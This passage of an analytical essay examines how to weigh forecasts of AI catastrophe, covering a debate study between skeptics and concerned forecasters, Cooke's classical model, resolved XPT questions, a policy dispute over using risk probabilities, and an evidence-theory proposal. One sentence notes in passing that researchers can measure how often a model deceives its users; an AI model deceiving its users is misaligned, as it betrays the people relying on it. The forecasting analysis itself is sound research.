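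Several popular topics hardly mattered to either group, including fast economic growth, mandatory testing of AI systems and whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue. Participants also disagreed about whether some events would mean a higher or lower risk. Of the 22 participants, ten thought a year of more than 15% world economic growth before 2070 would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that more dangerous AI was coming.

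Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, each group would learn the most from whether people like themselves changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. The median skeptic would ignore the alignment researchers entirely, so the question about them was the most likely to widen the disagreement. In the median pair, it would increase the gap from 30 points to about 33 on average, because the researchers would most likely not change their minds, which would worry only the concerned participant.

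### What has happened to the cruxes since

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but two have already begun to resolve. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the condition in the table looks met, although the study left the formal decision to a panel at Open Philanthropy. The skeptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. By their own forecasts, it should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20%, slightly lower than before, and the median skeptic would put it at 0.12%.

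The question about alignment researchers seems likely to be answered "no". Three of the five named people, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano, spoke publicly about the danger in 2026. Their statements don't show what they would have said in 2023, but Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is hard to read as a sign that he has halved his estimate. If he hasn't, a "yes" would require three of the other four to have halved theirs. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 32% if the answer was "no".

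Participants may not react to new evidence as they predicted. The concerned group generally expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to GPT-4. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by five points during the two-month study, while the best crux was expected to close only about one point of the median pair's gap by 2030. FRI could check the predictions now by asking the same 22 people for new estimates and comparing these with the estimates they said they would give after a "yes" or a "no".

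### Where the two sides still differed

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI will end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity will go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

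Skeptics and the concerned group place the burden of proof differently, so simple arithmetic can give them very different numbers. One participant explained that skeptics list the events needed for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group does the same with the events needed for humanity to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The calculation is the same, so most of the disagreement comes from which outcome each person treats as the default.

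The groups also disagreed about how fast the world changes. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the skeptics expected physical skills, deployment and the last few difficult tasks to take much longer. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not widely deploy it, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

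How much a catastrophe has to include explains only part of the gap. When the question changed from a million-year collapse to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, so the groups weren't mainly arguing about whether a few people would survive in remote places. They came much closer on the broader set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years mentioned earlier, which included severe drops in population or wellbeing. Even there, they expected the harm at different times:

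| Period | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The name "skeptic" is slightly misleading, because many of the skeptics thought their own numbers were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A survey that covers only the risk by 2100 shows a large disagreement between people who may have similar fears about the next thousand years. It also doesn't show whether they want different policies, since one skeptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death should lead to the same response.

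### Effort and identity after eighty hours

An ESPAI respondent probably had about half a minute for the extinction question. The median skeptic here worked for 80 hours and changed their estimate by 0.02 percentage points, so lack of time can't be the main reason these two groups disagree.

More time to think could still affect ESPAI's median. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly and could defend their views, and the skeptics had spent months on the XPT. These participants had less left to learn than a researcher who has never thought about the subject. Extra time did change their answers to an unfamiliar question, which asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes and 17% after about an hour, so an event that had raised their estimate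 of the risk now slightly lowered it. The longer version included some clarifications, which may explain part of the change. The hour-long answers still differed widely, with one person at 90% and another at 6%.

The study is weaker evidence about the role of identity. The groups trusted people like themselves, which is consistent with loyalty to a camp. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. Both explanations predict the same answers. FRI also didn't tell participants that a particular answer would pay better, so the study can't measure how much a reward for accuracy would narrow the gap, as it did in the experiments with American partisans. Sorting people into "skeptic" and "concerned" groups could even have strengthened their loyalties.

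Pure pretence seems unlikely, because participants had to defend their numbers for weeks against opponents' follow-up questions, and six of the 11 concerned people moved towards the skeptics. Biased reasoning is harder to rule out, because a person can sincerely study the arguments for 80 hours and still give more credit to the ones they like. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that personality matters. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

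The two sides may also have an honest disagreement that a debate can't settle. To move from 0.12% to 20%, the median skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the skeptics' own forecasts, a METR finding of dangerous abilities would be only about ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming, so they would need two or three such findings, each independent of the others. No such findings emerged during the eight weeks of conversation.

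## Whether skill on checkable questions carries over

The skeptics and the concerned group still disagreed widely after months of debate, so anyone who needs a single estimate has to decide whom to trust. One approach is to score people on nearer-term questions with known answers, then give the better scorers' forecasts of AI catastrophe more weight. This works only if skill on the nearer-term questions carries over.

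### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a formal version of this approach, now known as the classical model. Analysts have used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and rising seas. Each expert answers the questions the analysts care about, plus about ten test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The true value should fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles nine times out of ten.

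With ten test questions, an expert should therefore expect about one true value outside that range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that bad luck alone would put three or more outside it 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The full calibration score also uses the middle number. The three percentiles divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Let p be the share that a range should contain, s the share it does contain, and N the number of test questions. The mismatch is

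2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. Higher scores are better.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. For each question, this score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the ranges, where p is the probability assigned to a range and r is the fraction of the plausible scale it covers. Analysts multiply the two scores, drop experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, and weight the rest in proportion to the product.

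Here is an invented panel of three experts who answered ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Expert | Typical percentiles | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20, 30, 40 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 93% |
| Omar | 28, 30, 32 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Fay | 10, 45, 80 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 7% |

Omar's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so he fails any reasonable cutoff. Fay's ranges are well calibrated but too wide to be much use, so Dana gets nearly all the weight.

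Real panels can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke describe one in which nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species in the Great Lakes. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than two in a billion, and two people received all the weight. The two-person combination scored 0.93 on the test questions, against 0.04 for an equal average of all nine. But dropping the other seven experts barely changed the median damage estimates and mainly narrowed the ranges around them.

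Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 panels with 516 experts, only 133 of whom passed a conventional 5% test of calibration. To check whether the good scorers had just been lucky, they randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

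Cooke and his colleagues set each expert's weight using 80% of the test questions and checked the weights on the other 20%. The weighted combination beat an equal average in 42 of the 49 panels. It did better because its ranges were narrower, although its calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54 on average). Cooke was evaluating his own method, but the result is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at stating their uncertainty. ESPAI's medians count every respondent equally.

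### How close a test question has to be

These checks show that skill on some test questions carries over to other test questions in the same field. We mostly don't know whether it carries over to the target questions, which are the ones the analysts wanted answered, because their true values are rarely available. Colson and Cooke report that true values for the target questions later became available in only two of 45 early studies, and in none of the 33 that followed.

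The test questions also have to be similar to the target questions. Experts do no better than other people on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores on them don't predict their performance in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend test questions on the same subject and in exactly the same format as the target questions. They see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to transfer to another, and cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

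By that standard, a test for forecasters of AI extinction would consist of yes-or-no questions about rare and unprecedented events, where even a hundred outcomes reveal little about skill. Colson and Cooke's ideal target for expert judgment is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Scientists could measure it in principle, and they have related measurements, such as its toxicity in animals. Colson and Cooke consider expert judgment unsuitable where no relevant measurements exist, as with the behavior of a god. AI extinction falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users, but no data connect that rate to the chance of a catastrophe.

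*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem for AI timelines. A forecaster who is well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a test next year may be badly calibrated on when AI will match humans in general. The review cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. The review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who know forecasting.

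### The first XPT questions with answers

The XPT can test directly whether skill carries over, because its participants forecast nearby events as well as extinction by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes how the participants did.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

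| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A year after the gold-medal result, several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

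Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

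Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. Weighting forecasters by their scores would therefore give the trend formula more weight than most people, even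 though it can only put the chance of extinction at zero, because extinction has never happened.

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What equal accuracy does and doesn't show

The superforecasters and the AI experts were equally accurate on the resolved questions as a whole, so their overall accuracy is not a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. This doesn't show that the two groups are equally good at judging extinction, or that the truth lies between their numbers.

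The AI questions taken alone favor the experts, but by an uncertain amount. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as one, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1.

Being right about the speed of AI progress is also different from being right about its danger. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. If a superforecaster who had expected slow progress became certain that it would be rapid, and raised their estimate of extinction by the same factor, the estimate would go from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%. The olympiad result is therefore a reason to raise the low estimates somewhat, but it can't settle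 the disagreement.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against a link than they look. With at most 169 people, a true correlation of zero could easily produce an observed one anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15, so a weak relationship would be hard to tell from none. A skill measure based on only 38 questions is also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, the result conflicts with the earlier finding that participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave much lower risk estimates. If that pattern came from better judgment in general, the people who best predicted actual events should also have been less worried, but they weren't.

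A different group of forecasters produced a similar result. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, about what AI would achieve that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with what happened. Three quarters of the respondents also gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

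Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on the economy, expecting three leading AI companies to reach annualized revenue of $16 billion when the companies reached $30.4 billion. On benchmarks related to AI research, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than people who expected them later (p = 0.39).

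Epoch AI suggests one reason why such questions don't separate the camps. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about whether those scores bring AI closer to replacing human workers. The skeptics in FRI's debate study likewise expected highly capable AI but slow deployment. Questions about deployment would therefore be a better test than questions about benchmark scores.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

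### Should governments use the numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply that claim even to the best forecasters. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is from past experience with similar events, known as a reference class. Car insurers, for example, can use the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

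Forecasters of some risks can also work from a tested model, but no comparable model exists for AI. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. No one would expect aliens because of that record, since predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

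They add that it is very hard to tell from scores whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability, while G does the same except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

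Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, luck affects them almost equally, and a rough calculation lowers the requirement to about 100,000 events under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and the others add nothing to the comparison. An organizer who asked only about rare events could therefore distinguish G from F with about 1,000 questions, so the difference is hard to detect but not undetectable. The alien objection is harder to answer, because 1,000 questions about floods and plane crashes would still not be about AI.

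Molly Hickman, who worked on the XPT before moving to Metaculus, wrote a reply defending the use of probabilities. She argued that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, while numbers make a disagreement precise. Forecasters also reveal the assumptions behind their views when they say how an event would change their probabilities. In her view, forecasters who state numbers can also be held to them, so someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress loses credibility when dismissing AI as hype.

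One of Hickman's examples shows how numbers expose assumptions, though not in the way Hickman intended. A person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Nobody could have found that mistake if the person had only said "very unlikely".

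Hickman also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their own estimate when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay similarly objected that if forecasts are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle that no track record could confirm or refute.

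The XPT results support parts of both positions. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, accuracy on nearer-term questions didn't show whose extinction estimates to trust. Those estimates varied widely: the 75th percentile among experts was 12%, while the 25th percentile among superforecasters was too close to zero to see on a graph. The participants' written reasons also contained little quantitative modeling.

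Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts, because earlier research had found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. The resolved questions on AI don't support that, since the experts on average gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought it reasonable to forecast AI milestones. They may be right, but the XPT's forecasters did poorly on them over three years.

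Hickman's argument about accountability holds for the speed of AI progress. Everyone can see how wrong the superforecasters were about the olympiad because they had written 2.3%. The argument doesn't extend to extinction, where no outcome will expose a bad number in time. Written estimates can still help readers catch contradictions, but a survey that asks for a single number gives them nothing to check it against. The debate study also asked how each estimate would change after nearer events, so its readers can check whether the answers are consistent.

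### Stating ignorance separately

A forecaster with no relevant skill can still answer 5%, and readers can't tell from the number how little skill went into it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for more than a single probability. Lohn distinguishes randomness, such as which side of a die comes up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. Probability handles randomness well, but uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance.

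Lohn's tools come from evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. For example, someone might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. At least one side has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. At least two sides have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judged only by the sides they had seen would put the probability at 1/3.

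An expert's view then becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). For the die, C, N and I are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Lohn applies this to the skeptics and the concerned group in FRI's debate study, whose median estimates at the start were 0.1% and 25%:

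| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

With these invented numbers, both groups see equally strong evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and they disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for such numbers, so this is only a possibility. The example also shows a weakness of the formula, because the concerned group's 25% depends entirely on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If N were 0.0005 instead of 0.0015, the probability would be 50%.

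Combining experts' estimates involves further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and the remaining 85% and 80% count as certainty that there won't be one. The weight on both expecting a catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the weight on both expecting none is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.04. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03 and Plausibility rises to 0.32.

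| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| The experts are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The experts are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
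| As above, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on the analyst's assumptions. Asking the experts how much they don't know would settle which row to use, but not which rule. Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, but AI researchers who have read the same reports are not independent. For people who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and gives a Belief of 5% for the two experts at 30% reliability.

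If surveys recorded ignorance separately from probability, people who write 50% because they have no idea could report ignorance instead, which wouldn't raise the mean. Paying people for "don't know" answers helped narrow the gap between American partisans' answers, but Lohn's method offers the option without payment, so people who want to look well informed may not use it.

This method does little to make respondents put in more effort. Someone who spends half a minute on an extinction question can give three careless numbers about as easily as one. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had less practice. The method is meant to improve how risk is described and communicated, more than how accurately it is measured.

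Lohn's method also doesn't remove the motive to mislead. The payment rules described earlier need a single probability and an outcome, and Lohn offers no similar rule to reward people for honestly stating their ignorance. And it gives advocates more numbers to choose from. From the concerned group's row above, a campaigner could quote a Plausibility of 99.85% and an opponent a Belief of 0.05%, and both would be quoting the same people correctly. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and thinks these could motivate stronger policy.

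ESPAI could test the idea by asking a random half of its respondents, after the extinction question, how strong they think the evidence is on each side. If most people who answered 5% reported almost no evidence either way, readers would know to treat the median as a guess. If they reported strong evidence against a catastrophe and a little for it, the 5% would be closer to a considered estimate, though its accuracy would still be untested.
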